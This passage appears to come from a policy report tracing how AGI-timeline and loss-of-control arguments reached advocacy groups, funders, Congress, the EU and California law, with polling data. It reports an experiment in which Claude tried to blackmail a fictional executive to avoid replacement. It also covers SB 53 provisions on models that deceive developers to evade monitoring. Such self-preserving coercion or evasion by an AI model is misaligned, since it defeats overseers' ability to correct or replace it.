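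The group mentioned that the authors were uncertain, then pointed readers to news that Google was urging its staff to hurry because the final race to AGI had begun, and that AI agents had improved quickly in recent months. Neither fact is much evidence for 2027 over 2031. The group then argued that the United States must act "whether superintelligent AI systems emerge in one year or ten", so its request did not depend on the date. That is prudent lobbying, because a request that depended on 2027 would lose its force in 2028. It also means that the group used the timeline to get attention.

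The Center for AI Policy had already called for national security audits of the most advanced AI systems before *AI 2027* was published. Its *CAIP Calls for Mandatory National Security Audits* (2025), dated 12 March, describes the group's answer to a White House call for ideas, and its *Response to OSTP RFI* calls audits the "number one priority". The published scenario cannot have inspired a request made three weeks earlier. Kingdon's image of advocates as surfers waiting for a wave fits better, because the group had its solution ready when *AI 2027* appeared. The ideas may still have had a common source, because Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, had been the group's first chief executive. The April piece introduced the scenario's authors as a team of experts without mentioning that connection.

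The group had also scaled back its requests. *Introducing the Center for AI Policy* describes its original plan for a "stop button", a federal authority that would license advanced AI, monitor hardware and have emergency powers to shut down development. The group kept promoting similar legislation, but it asked the Trump administration for audits, more agents to enforce export controls on chips, and protection for civilians against drone attacks, which has little to do with AGI.

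### Grants and fellowships

Much of the money for this work came from Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker for which Carlsmith wrote his report. Its main donor is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and it has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with limited resources. In 2019 it gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CSET's founder, Jason Matheny, later became president of RAND, which then also received money from Open Philanthropy.

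Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, a grant record from Moskovitz's foundation, lists a gift of $10.5 million in October 2023. Two later Good Ventures records, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* and *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*, list $2.5 million each, in April 2024 and May 2025. Open Philanthropy lists two more gifts, of $6 million and $5 million, which brings the total to $26.5 million. Matheny could decide how to spend the money. He put the 2023 gift into a technology policy training programme, RAND's graduate school, a centre for the study of China and a research fund. Luke Muehlhauser, who compiled the 2012 timeline of early warnings about AI, recommended that gift. Open Philanthropy counts it as work on risks from advanced AI, although most of what the gift paid for is also useful to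 people who don't think about extinction.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs fellowships that place people who know about technology in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in such posts (summarised in Fortune, 2023). Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, claims that every fellow who had finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. Like the young physicists who took up Feynman diagrams, the fellows may have their largest effect years later, when some of them run the offices they once assisted.

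### Briefing lawmakers one at a time

Most briefings are private, unlike testimony such as Mark Beall's to a House committee in June 2025, so outsiders depend on what the briefers publish. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to ban superintelligence, publishes a good deal. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez) describes 140 introductory meetings in Britain between September 2024 and February 2026, all but 14 with parliamentarians in person rather than only their staff. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) reports that the group had briefed 279 lawmakers across several countries, and more than 90 American congressional offices, by March 2026.

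In Britain, ControlAI asked each politician to sign a four-sentence statement. It begins with the 2023 extinction warning, praises specialised AI for science and medicine, describes superintelligence as a threat to national security, and asks the government to deliver the binding regulation it had promised. Parliamentary staff and MPs predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". ControlAI kept the word, and the statement had 125 signatures by 5 May 2026. But the statement doesn't give a timeline, describe an AI takeoff or explain why an AI system would have the wrong goals, which makes it as easy to sign as the 2023 warning.

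Is 125 a lot? lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, written with a co-author, compares the campaign with eight others and ranks it among the fastest in recent British politics. Both writers belong to a group that ControlAI staff helped to found, which they disclose. Their own data support a more modest claim if we count only MPs:

| Campaign | MPs who signed | Time | MPs per year |
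|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | About 46 | 16 months | About 35 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 192 | 5.5 years | About 35 |
| People's Pledge (referendum on the EU) | 87 | 12 months | 87 |

ControlAI's other 79 signatories sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Matching Zero Hour is still impressive for about three staff with no contacts in Parliament, because MPs had been arguing about climate change for decades, whereas many had never thought about superintelligence.

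García Martínez describes the growth much as a threshold model would. The first ten supporters were the hardest to win, the next thirty or forty came steadily with each briefing, and after that supporters introduced their colleagues. She writes that the message now spreads "faster and faster", but the signatures do not show this acceleration. In its impact report, which covers results up to January 2026, ControlAI claims more than 110 British supporters, or about eight a month since December 2024. The rise to 125 by early May averaged about five a month. Staff may have spent less time collecting names, since by then they were also arguing for a ban.

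Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that ControlAI wrote the bill to ban superintelligence that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026. This is evidence on the fourth rung, although Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* considered the bill unlikely to get much further without government support. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it, and the government declined, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. By May, 93 members of the two Houses had signed the milder statement.

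Lawmakers who accept the argument then change it again. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), Luciana Berger, a peer who leads the campaign in the House of Lords, says success would mean that the government recognises superintelligence as a threat but also invests heavily in Britain's own AI, because the country depends on American and Chinese models. ControlAI's statement includes no call for such investment. Lord Hunt, another peer, restates the danger for a security audience in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. He cites the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, and warns that countries in an arms race could lose control of their own military systems.

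### Scenarios and exercises for officials

*The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, gave European institutions five scenarios. They differ in whether automated research brings rapid progress or progress levels off, and in whether one actor or several control the most advanced systems. The scenarios range from "Plateau" to an intelligence explosion, and each has two endings. In "Plateau", developers run out of good training data, American investment dries up and Europe gains ground with smaller, cheaper models. It ends either with useful AI available to nearly everyone or with a wave of automated hacking after researchers strip the safeguards from an openly available model.

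A set of five scenarios is hard to mistake for a prediction about 2027. It also remains useful if one scenario proves wrong. In "Plateau", AI progress levels off during 2026, which did not happen, but an official can discard that scenario and keep the other four. However, officials can also choose whichever scenario requires them to do the least. The centre tries to prevent this by telling them that "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely". It also adapts the stakes to its audience, warning that concentrated control of AI threatens the sovereignty of others, particularly the EU.

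In a tabletop exercise, officials act the scenario out. Organisers assign roles, such as president or head of an AI company. They announce a development, ask the players what they will do, and then announce the consequences. The Center for AI Policy ran one on AI threats to emergency services, and its director said the discussion should be a wake-up call for the government. Exercises are good at exposing gaps, such as the lack of any agency with the authority to shut down a data centre. They are not evidence that the emergency will happen, because everyone has to accept the premise to play, but players may still come away more convinced that it will. The psychologist John Carroll reported in 1978 that people who imagined one candidate winning an American presidential election then thought that result more likely.

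### What established institutes did with the dates

The large Washington institutes took up the subject of AI risk more readily than the timeline. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (February 2025), by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, treats AGI as plausible and its arrival as uncertain. It lists five problems for defence planners. One is AI systems that act as independent agents, which includes loss of control, the end point of the original narrative. The others are decisive new weapons, shifts in the balance of power, help for amateurs who want weapons of mass destruction, and instability.

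*Catalyzing Crisis* (June 2024), a primer by Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), similarly adapts arguments about AI risk for national security readers by sorting the possible catastrophes. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (January 2026) reports on a workshop where experts disagreed over whether automating AI research would lead to explosive progress or run into bottlenecks. It recommends better ways to track automation. By contrast, Mark MacCarthy's *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?*, published by the Brookings Institution in July 2023, argues that policymakers should deal with more immediate risks first.

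The arguments in the four documents don't depend on AGI arriving by 2027. An institute that expects to be advising governments in 2035 has good reason to avoid a date that could embarrass it, and officials can use a list of dangers under almost any timeline. But a list without a date gives them no particular reason to act this year.

### The charge that donors bought the influence

In October 2023, Politico described the fellows as part of a network pushing Washington to focus on AI's long-term risks, which critics feared would draw Congress away from present harms. That December, according to VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*, Politico reported that RAND researchers had been key influences on President Biden's executive order on AI, in a year when RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy. In February 2024, Politico reported on lobbying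 by the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety.

The evidence about the order is unusually direct. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes Matheny telling an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due the following week. A RAND spokesperson later described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. A letter to Matheny dated 13 September 2024, on the website of the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), treats that description as an attempt to play down an "outsized role" and alleges that the order protects established AI companies.

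Critics with quite different views made the charge. The Senate letter objected to regulation that could discourage innovation. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought it improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder has an interest, and he saw the AI industry as the beneficiary. VentureBeat noted that Open Philanthropy's chief executive was married to the president of Anthropic. Because of ties like these, critics often make this charge alongside a separate one, that AI companies promote talk of extinction for profit.

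Defenders can argue that "covertly", Fortune's word for the funders' influence, is an overstatement because the funders publish the recipient, amount, month and purpose of their grants. But visitors to a senator's office would not know who pays the aide they are meeting just because the grant is listed in a database. Stretton's objection concerns the conflict of interest, so it would stand even if every grant were public.

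They also reply that industry spends far more. García Martínez quotes a count of 299 federal lobbyists in 2024: 126 for Amazon, 90 for Alphabet, 65 for Meta and 18 for OpenAI. She adds that technology companies and investors were putting up to $200 million into campaign groups for the 2026 elections. In Britain, lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings between late 2024 and the end of 2025 in which the AI industry or its supporters discussed AI, against about one for ControlAI. They concede that the comparison is uneven, since ControlAI mostly approaches backbenchers. The American count is also uneven, because Amazon's lobbyists deal with tax, labour and shipping too. Even allowing generously for these problems, the donors' network looks small beside the companies. But a dozen fellows could have had a large influence on the narrower question of catastrophic risk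 in 2023, when few other people in Washington had worked on it.

The most substantive reply is that prominent scientists reached similar conclusions without being paid by these donors. Geoffrey Hinton is the clearest example. Yoshua Bengio is a less clear one because his Montreal institute accepted a $2.4 million grant from Open Philanthropy in 2017, although he became publicly alarmed only in 2023. The scientists' agreement makes it hard to argue that donors invented the concern, but donors could still have determined how quickly it reached Congress.

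The history of the Center for AI Policy does not fit the simplest version of the charge, that donors were buying alarm about AI. The Center was among the bluntest groups in Washington about extinction, and in 2025 its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, announced that traditional donors would not fund it and that it would have to close within 30 days unless it found other money. Its *AI Policy Weekly #77* records it winding down. RAND, meanwhile, kept receiving gifts and published a report in May 2025 which found that AI would have great difficulty killing everyone, though the researchers could not rule it out. Donors may have had more influence by deciding which organisations survived, and so which version of the argument officials heard.

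### What the records can prove

Grant records show who paid whom and when, and the date alone can weaken a claim that a grant influenced a policy. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $10.5 million in October 2023, the month Biden signed the executive order on AI, so that grant can hardly have paid for much of RAND's work on the text. An earlier grant, from April 2023, is more likely to have done so. The size of a grant also needs to be compared with the recipient's budget. RAND takes in several hundred million dollars a year, mostly from government, so even $15 million was a small part of its income, though probably a large part of its AI spending.

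The Center for AI Policy's staff recorded 406 meetings with congressional staff in two years, and three draft bills in which offices accepted its edits. The three bills are much better evidence of influence than the meetings, because an edit leaves a record that others can check.

Staffing records have a different weakness, because offices choose their fellows. Suppose 6 of 10 offices with an AI fellow later sponsor a bill on catastrophic risk, compared with 10 of 100 offices without one. The fellows may not explain the gap between 60% and 10%. If the ten offices asked for a fellow because they already planned to work on AI, they might have sponsored the same six bills with anyone in the job. A fairer comparison would use offices that asked for a fellow and did not get one. Fellowship programmes probably know which offices those were, and publishing the list, even without names, would do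 more to settle the argument over whether funders buy influence than another tally of grants.

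## Legislatures and governments

Legislatures publish what members said, which witnesses they heard and how a bill's wording changed between versions, so the ladder of evidence is easier to apply to them than to private briefings. The lowest rung is the appearance of a word from the narrative. The official record has plenty of examples, and many of them are misleading.

### What a word count misses

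Mentions of "artificial intelligence" in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries rose 21% from 2023 to 2024, according to Stanford University's AI Index. The count includes requests for money for AI in hospitals as well as warnings of extinction, so it measures interest in AI rather than the spread of arguments about AI risk.

Counting narrower terms would only partly solve the problem. On 16 May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired a Senate subcommittee on technology, read out Sam Altman's 2015 statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman responded about jobs, and another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, had to point out that Altman still hadn't named his worst fear. A search for "existence of humanity" would count this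 exchange as a discussion of extinction.

### The Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024

That was the first of six hearings that Blumenthal's subcommittee held under the title "Oversight of AI". Leach (2026) analysed all 15 hours of testimony in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*. She sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then coded passages of about three lines each for shared assumptions about AI. She counts 21 witnesses but later describes industry representatives as ten of sixteen participants, so their share was either 48% or 62%, depending on which total is right.

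Leach found three assumptions that industry witnesses often voiced and senators took up: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop its development, and American AI companies advance American values. The claim about benefits lost its qualifications as it spread, much as the date in *AI 2027* did. Altman said AI might one day help cure cancer but current systems could not. In the next hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

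The assumption that AI development is inevitable did the most to limit the influence of AI risk arguments. Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had both signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, testified at the second hearing. Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but he rejected a pause, the best-known proposal for responding to such a short timeline. He said, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared AI to a gold rush. Leach argues that believing AI can't be stopped makes a legislator's job easier, because the legislator doesn't have to decide whether to stop it. Blumenthal may also just have been making a political forecast, which turned out to be correct.

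The three assumptions Leach identified do not include loss of control, but this is weak evidence that witnesses seldom raised it, because she was looking for beliefs that served the industry and is openly sceptical of AGI. A researcher who coded the same transcripts for warnings would have found some, including Altman's eventual answer that his industry could "cause significant harm to the world".

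### Two races with China

On 25 June 2025, the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party heard three witnesses on AI. One was Mark Beall, who led government affairs at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, and had helped set up the Pentagon's AI centre. He told members that the United States was in two races with China, according to the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). The first is a familiar contest for commercial and military advantage. The second is a race towards superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time" because people might lose control of the result.

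Beall had good reason to separate the commercial race from the race to superintelligence, because they call for different policies. A country in a commercial race should usually go faster, but if whoever builds superintelligence is likely to lose control of it, going faster brings disaster closer for both countries.

He was more cautious when he spoke to the committee than in his written statement. The statement said the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived" and raised the possibility of a treaty. He left out both points when he spoke, and shortened "existential crisis" to "crisis". He asked for a classified programme to measure the risk of losing control, and for a "narrow dialogue" with China if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent. He joked that he wasn't suggesting anyone send Beijing a Facebook friend request. He also recommended protecting American technology from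 Chinese theft and promoting it through deregulation, which are policies for the commercial race.

Some members treated the two races as one. In his opening statement, before Beall spoke, Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* and said it showed humans fighting a "rogue AI army" that had broken free of their control. Within a few sentences, he had moved on to the danger of AI controlled by Beijing, saying that China was trying to dominate AGI and would use it to surveil and suppress Americans. After Beall's testimony, Ritchie Torres, another Democrat, wanted AI dominance pursued with the urgency of the Manhattan Project because he thought the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century. That follows only if the country can control what it has built, which Beall had questioned.

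Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described an experiment in which his company's model, Claude, tried to blackmail a fictional executive who was about to replace it. He said that models from every major AI company behaved similarly in such tests. He concluded, "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China", and recommended tighter controls on chip exports. He argued that American companies look for this behaviour and publish what they find. The experiment showed a problem with an American product, but it had become a reason to worry about Chinese ones. Neal Dunn, a Republican, asked whether he should be worried about the blackmail, and Clark told him he shouldn't. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese system could behave well for six months and then change.

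One member, Jill Tokuda, kept Beall's argument intact. *Washington is waking up to AGI*, an account of the hearing in the newsletter Transformer, quotes her asking whether a loss of control by any country, "including our own", could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. She treated China as one of several places where control could be lost.

Rivalry with China helped the argument get a hearing. It brought in a committee with its own staff and a Republican chairman, and Transformer wrote that the members showed a level of awareness that would have been unthinkable months earlier. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, said he suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues. But he also concluded that the United States had to win, and asked whether too much attention to safety could slow it down. Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think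 tank, replied, "Absolutely." Mahnken suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about risk, although specialists had read a Communist Party document from July 2024 as a sign that the party's leaders were worried about AI safety.

The two arguments therefore supported some of the same policies but not others. Someone who fears China and someone who fears uncontrolled AI can both support chip controls, better security at AI companies and government testing. Only the second has a reason to slow American companies down, and the first can object that China would not slow down too. In their opening statements, none of the witnesses asked for a pause.

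At the hearing, Clark told the House committee that timelines were so short that states should keep the power to act if Congress did not. A week later, the Senate voted 99–1 against a moratorium on state AI laws. The vote may not have been a response to Clark's argument, because many of the moratorium's opponents were concerned about child safety and copyright, as Lima-Strong (2025) reports in *It’s Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium*.

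Leach coded themes across six hearings, while the House evidence is a single transcript from a committee on China, so it does not prove that Congress became more worried about losing control of AI between 2023 and 2025. Rivalry with China was already a theme in the Senate, where Chris Coons wanted AI that would strengthen democracy against the "Chinese system". The clearest difference is that industry witnesses in Leach's examples invoked China to argue for lighter rules, while Beall and Clark invoked it to argue for government testing as well as speed.

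### The commission's Manhattan Project

Torres's comparison had appeared in an official recommendation seven months earlier. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up in 2000, publishes an annual report that Axios (2025) described as a roadmap for Congress. Its top recommendation in November 2024 was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Hyperdimensional, an AI policy newsletter). The commission defined AGI as AI that is at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, but added that it would outdo the sharpest human minds at every task, which describes superintelligence.

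The idea may have come from *Situational Awareness*, which fits in timing, audience and metaphor. Aschenbrenner had published the essay five months before, and national security officials were passing it around. He predicted that the government would end up running an AGI project, compared that project to the Manhattan Project, and argued that the United States had to stay ahead of China.

However, Americans have been calling for new Manhattan Projects for decades, on subjects from energy to cancer. The commission's report runs to almost 800 pages and mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in the passages that recommend the programme. It contains no extrapolation or date to compare with Aschenbrenner's. The evidence is therefore on the first rung, and only a draft or a commissioner's own account would move it higher. If the commissioners did borrow from the essay, they were selective,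 because their recommendation covered only the race, while Aschenbrenner also wrote at length about how hard it would be to control superintelligence.

One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The report gave no evidence for this, but a short news story with such a quotation will reach many more people than an 800-page document. The Manhattan Project metaphor is no longer tied to AGI. In November 2025, President Trump used it when he launched the Genesis Mission, a programme for using AI in scientific research.

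### Leaders who named a text

Vice President JD Vance is the most senior American official known to have read one of the forecasting essays. In May 2025 he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, who had recently interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, that he had read Kokotajlo's paper, meaning *AI 2027*. This puts Vance on the second rung rather than the third, because he didn't say the paper had changed his mind.

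Vance's other remarks suggest that *AI 2027* had not changed his thinking much. Three months earlier, at a summit in Paris, he had said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". When Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause and Americans could end up at the mercy of Chinese AI. In *AI 2027*, the fictional company carries on after seeing the warning signs for the same reason, which leads to the ending in which everyone dies. Vance may have accepted the story's account of the race but not of how it ends.

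Ursula von der Leyen's quotation of the extinction statement is on the same rung. She read the statement out in her annual address to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023 and attributed it to AI developers, academics and experts. Her proposals that followed had little to do with extinction. She promoted the EU's AI Act, which the Commission had drafted two years before the statement was published, and suggested an international panel on AI like the one on climate change. She also offered European AI start-ups the use of the EU's supercomputers to train their models.

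She later adopted a timeline too, telling a budget conference in May 2025 that the EU had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 but now expected it in 2026. When critics asked for evidence, the Commission cited, among other evidence, public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia. This claim is easier to trace than most in the official record, and it traces to the companies rather than to the essays.

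Britain went furthest in 2023. In October, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak warned that in the most extreme and unlikely cases, humanity could completely lose control of AI through superintelligence, but added that people shouldn't lose sleep over it. The following week, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration at his summit in Bletchley Park. The declaration warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The same phrase appears in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, in a recital that explains why the most capable general-purpose models need extra rules. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't impose duties. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, published in 2025, names loss of control as one of four risks that developers should assess.

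### Provisions that can be traced

The matching words in the Bletchley declaration and the AI Act are fourth-rung evidence, because they connect a rule to an earlier text. California law has a comparable case. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety had helped draft, he asked a group of academics for advice. Senator Scott Wiener, who had introduced SB 1047, then wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, and revised it to follow the group's report. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025.

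SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. Two of its provisions correspond closely to the final links of the narrative:

- The definition of a catastrophic risk includes a model that evades the control of its developer or user, if this could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.
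- The incidents that companies must report include a model deceiving its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and raises the risk of catastrophe.

Lawmakers would have had little reason to write the second provision unless they had heard the argument that an AI system may hide its goals. But SB 53 does not depend on AGI arriving by any date or on a rapid takeoff, and its threshold of 50 people is far short of extinction. Most of its duties are to disclose information, so someone who thinks AGI is a century away could support the whole law. Frazier (2025), in *Following Trump Executive Order on AI, Congress Must Act*, complained that state laws on AI laboratories are "often grounded in concerns about existential risk", though he wanted Congress to override those laws and so had a reason to make them sound speculative.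 SB 53 also covers help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, which worry many people who never think about superintelligence.

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a major federal bill on AI, in the House on 23 July 2026. It would require companies that train the most advanced models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept outside audits. The commerce secretary could also suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

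*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) traces the bill to a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June, more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face's systems. They later split the draft up because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees. The bill looks like a response to the attack because it appeared one week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, but the solution was ready before the event that drew attention to the problem, as Kingdon's theory would predict.

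In November, Trahan was rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the new version adds disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. This is the second link of the narrative and the mechanism that I. J. Good described in the 1960s. The provision was added between July and November, so researchers looking for its immediate source should start with what Trahan's office read and heard in those months. Candidates include the paper by 22 researchers, Anthropic's figures on its own automated research and Dario Amodei's essay, all from September, but the dates alone don't show which of them, if any, was the source. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

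The two versions would also treat state laws like SB 53 differently. Trahan's office said the original would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. The rewrite would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. The more a federal law borrows from the narrative, the less advocates need the state laws to survive, but a weak federal law that replaced them would leave advocates worse off than no federal law.

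The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar draws most heavily on the narrative. It would permanently ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. In the summary that WLRN quoted in September, superintelligence included any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance, which would also cover AGI. Associated Press' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports that a system counts if it exceeds human cognitive ability or if it is capable of planning and carrying out "the destruction or disempowerment of humanity".

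"Disempowerment" is a more useful clue to a text's origins than "superintelligence", because few people outside the AI risk literature use it in this sense. Carlsmith built his 2021 report around the word, but so many texts have used it since that it points to that literature in general rather than to a particular source. Landes writes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. The EU's AI Act uses the same number to identify models that may pose systemic risks. Sanders's staff may have copied it from the Act, or they and the EU may both have taken it from earlier technical discussions.

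### The official response of autumn 2026

Congress first responded to the summer's incidents by asking questions. On 10 August, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), a group of 19 House members, wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson demanding that the heads of the largest AI companies testify under oath. They cited the hacks and the threat to jobs. They called the incidents a possible "canary in the coal mine" and warned of a much larger catastrophe, but they did not mention AGI, superintelligence or extinction. Less than a month later, Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. He may have become more worried, or he may have thought milder language would suit a letter signed by 19 members.

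On 14 September, President Trump called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". Within two weeks he had agreed with President Xi Jinping to open talks on "super intelligence", the new official American term. On 29 September he and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement that includes internal and external safety auditors and leaves room for later regulation.

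The agreement with China sets up a dialogue about the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for the two countries to warn each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. InfoCom noted that the announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to make their own companies report incidents. The United States still has no federal law requiring this, so the channel may depend on legislation like the FRONTIER Act.

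In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had begun this work by establishing the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state news agency, and its report doesn't make clear whether the delegations had met. The proposal resembles the narrow dialogue Beall had asked for 17 months earlier, but the resemblance doesn't show that Bessent had heard of Beall.

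Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. The next day, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence. More than two dozen House members from both parties have since joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. One of its three chairs is Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Moran asked about the risks of automating AI research at the China committee's hearing in June 2025. Thirteen months later, in July 2026, he co-sponsored a bill that would require companies to be able to shut down their advanced systems. His record doesn't show what first persuaded him.

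By early December, Congress had still not agreed on what an AI law should contain. Sanders told the Senate that AI development was a national emergency. Some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against a special panel on AI, which would take work away from their own committees. Congress again found it easier to act on rivalry with China than on loss of control. The most prominent hearing since the election, on 3 December, was about Nvidia's chief executive and whether American chips could reach China. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring wrote that limits on chip exports might pass before the new Congress met.

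The new Democratic majorities are too small to pass most laws without Republican votes. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes, and at least 259 in the House. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. A law that Trump opposed would need at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives, so hearings are likely to come before legislation.

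### How a word can spread without its argument

Beall used "superintelligence" to distinguish a future danger from ordinary AI, but the Trump administration now uses the word for ordinary AI. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*, Trump decided that AI had a branding problem and renamed it. Using the grander name doesn't require any belief about takeoff, misaligned goals or loss of control, so a person can sign an accord on "Super Intelligence" and still think that the argument about superintelligence is a hoax.

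A simple test is to replace "superintelligence" with "AI" and see whether the sentence loses any meaning. VOA, which is funded by the American government, told readers that super intelligence is "commonly referred to as artificial intelligence" and called Hugging Face an "SI platform", where "AI platform" would mean the same thing. But if Beall's second race were towards "AI", it would be the same as his first, and his testimony would make no sense.

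China may not even have adopted the word. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use it, but China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. Even if China does use the White House's preferred name in joint talks, it may do so out of courtesy.

The table applies the distinction to eight examples.

| Speaker or text | Uses "AGI" or "superintelligence" | Raises loss of control |
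|---|---|---|
| US-China commission's AGI recommendation, 2024 | Yes | No |
| Krishnamoorthi's opening statement, 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Beall's opening statement, 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Clark's opening statement, 2025 | No | Yes |
| Mahnken's opening statement, 2025 | No | No |
| Letter from 19 House members, 2026 | No | Yes |
| Trump's new name for AI, 2026 | Yes | No |
| Sanders–Casar bill, 2026 | Yes | Yes |

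A search for "superintelligence" would find five of the eight examples, but only three of those five raise loss of control. It would also miss Clark and the House members, who raised loss of control in other words. Precision and recall are therefore both 60%, but the examples were chosen to show the range, so these figures don't estimate precision and recall for the whole record. Precision will probably fall as more officials adopt Trump's usage. Mentions of "superintelligence" in Congress could then rise steeply in 2027 even if no more members come to believe that AI might escape human control.

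The new usage also creates a problem for advocates of a ban. If "superintelligence" means the AI people already use, a proposal to ban it sounds like a proposal to ban chatbots. Sanders and Casar's bill defines the term, but most voters will only hear the name.

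## What the public believes and how much it cares

Pollsters recorded many of voters' opinions about AI in 2026. They can show whether opinion has changed only by repeating a question in the same words.

### What repeated questions show

| Question and group | First reading | Later reading | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov: concerned about AI ending humanity, US liberals | 42% (2023) | – | 61% (2026) |
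| YouGov: the same, US conservatives | 45% (2023) | – | 44% (2026) |
| Pew: more concerned than excited about AI, US adults | 37% (2021) | 52% (2023) | 50% (2025) |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good, US adults | 40% (2023) | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |

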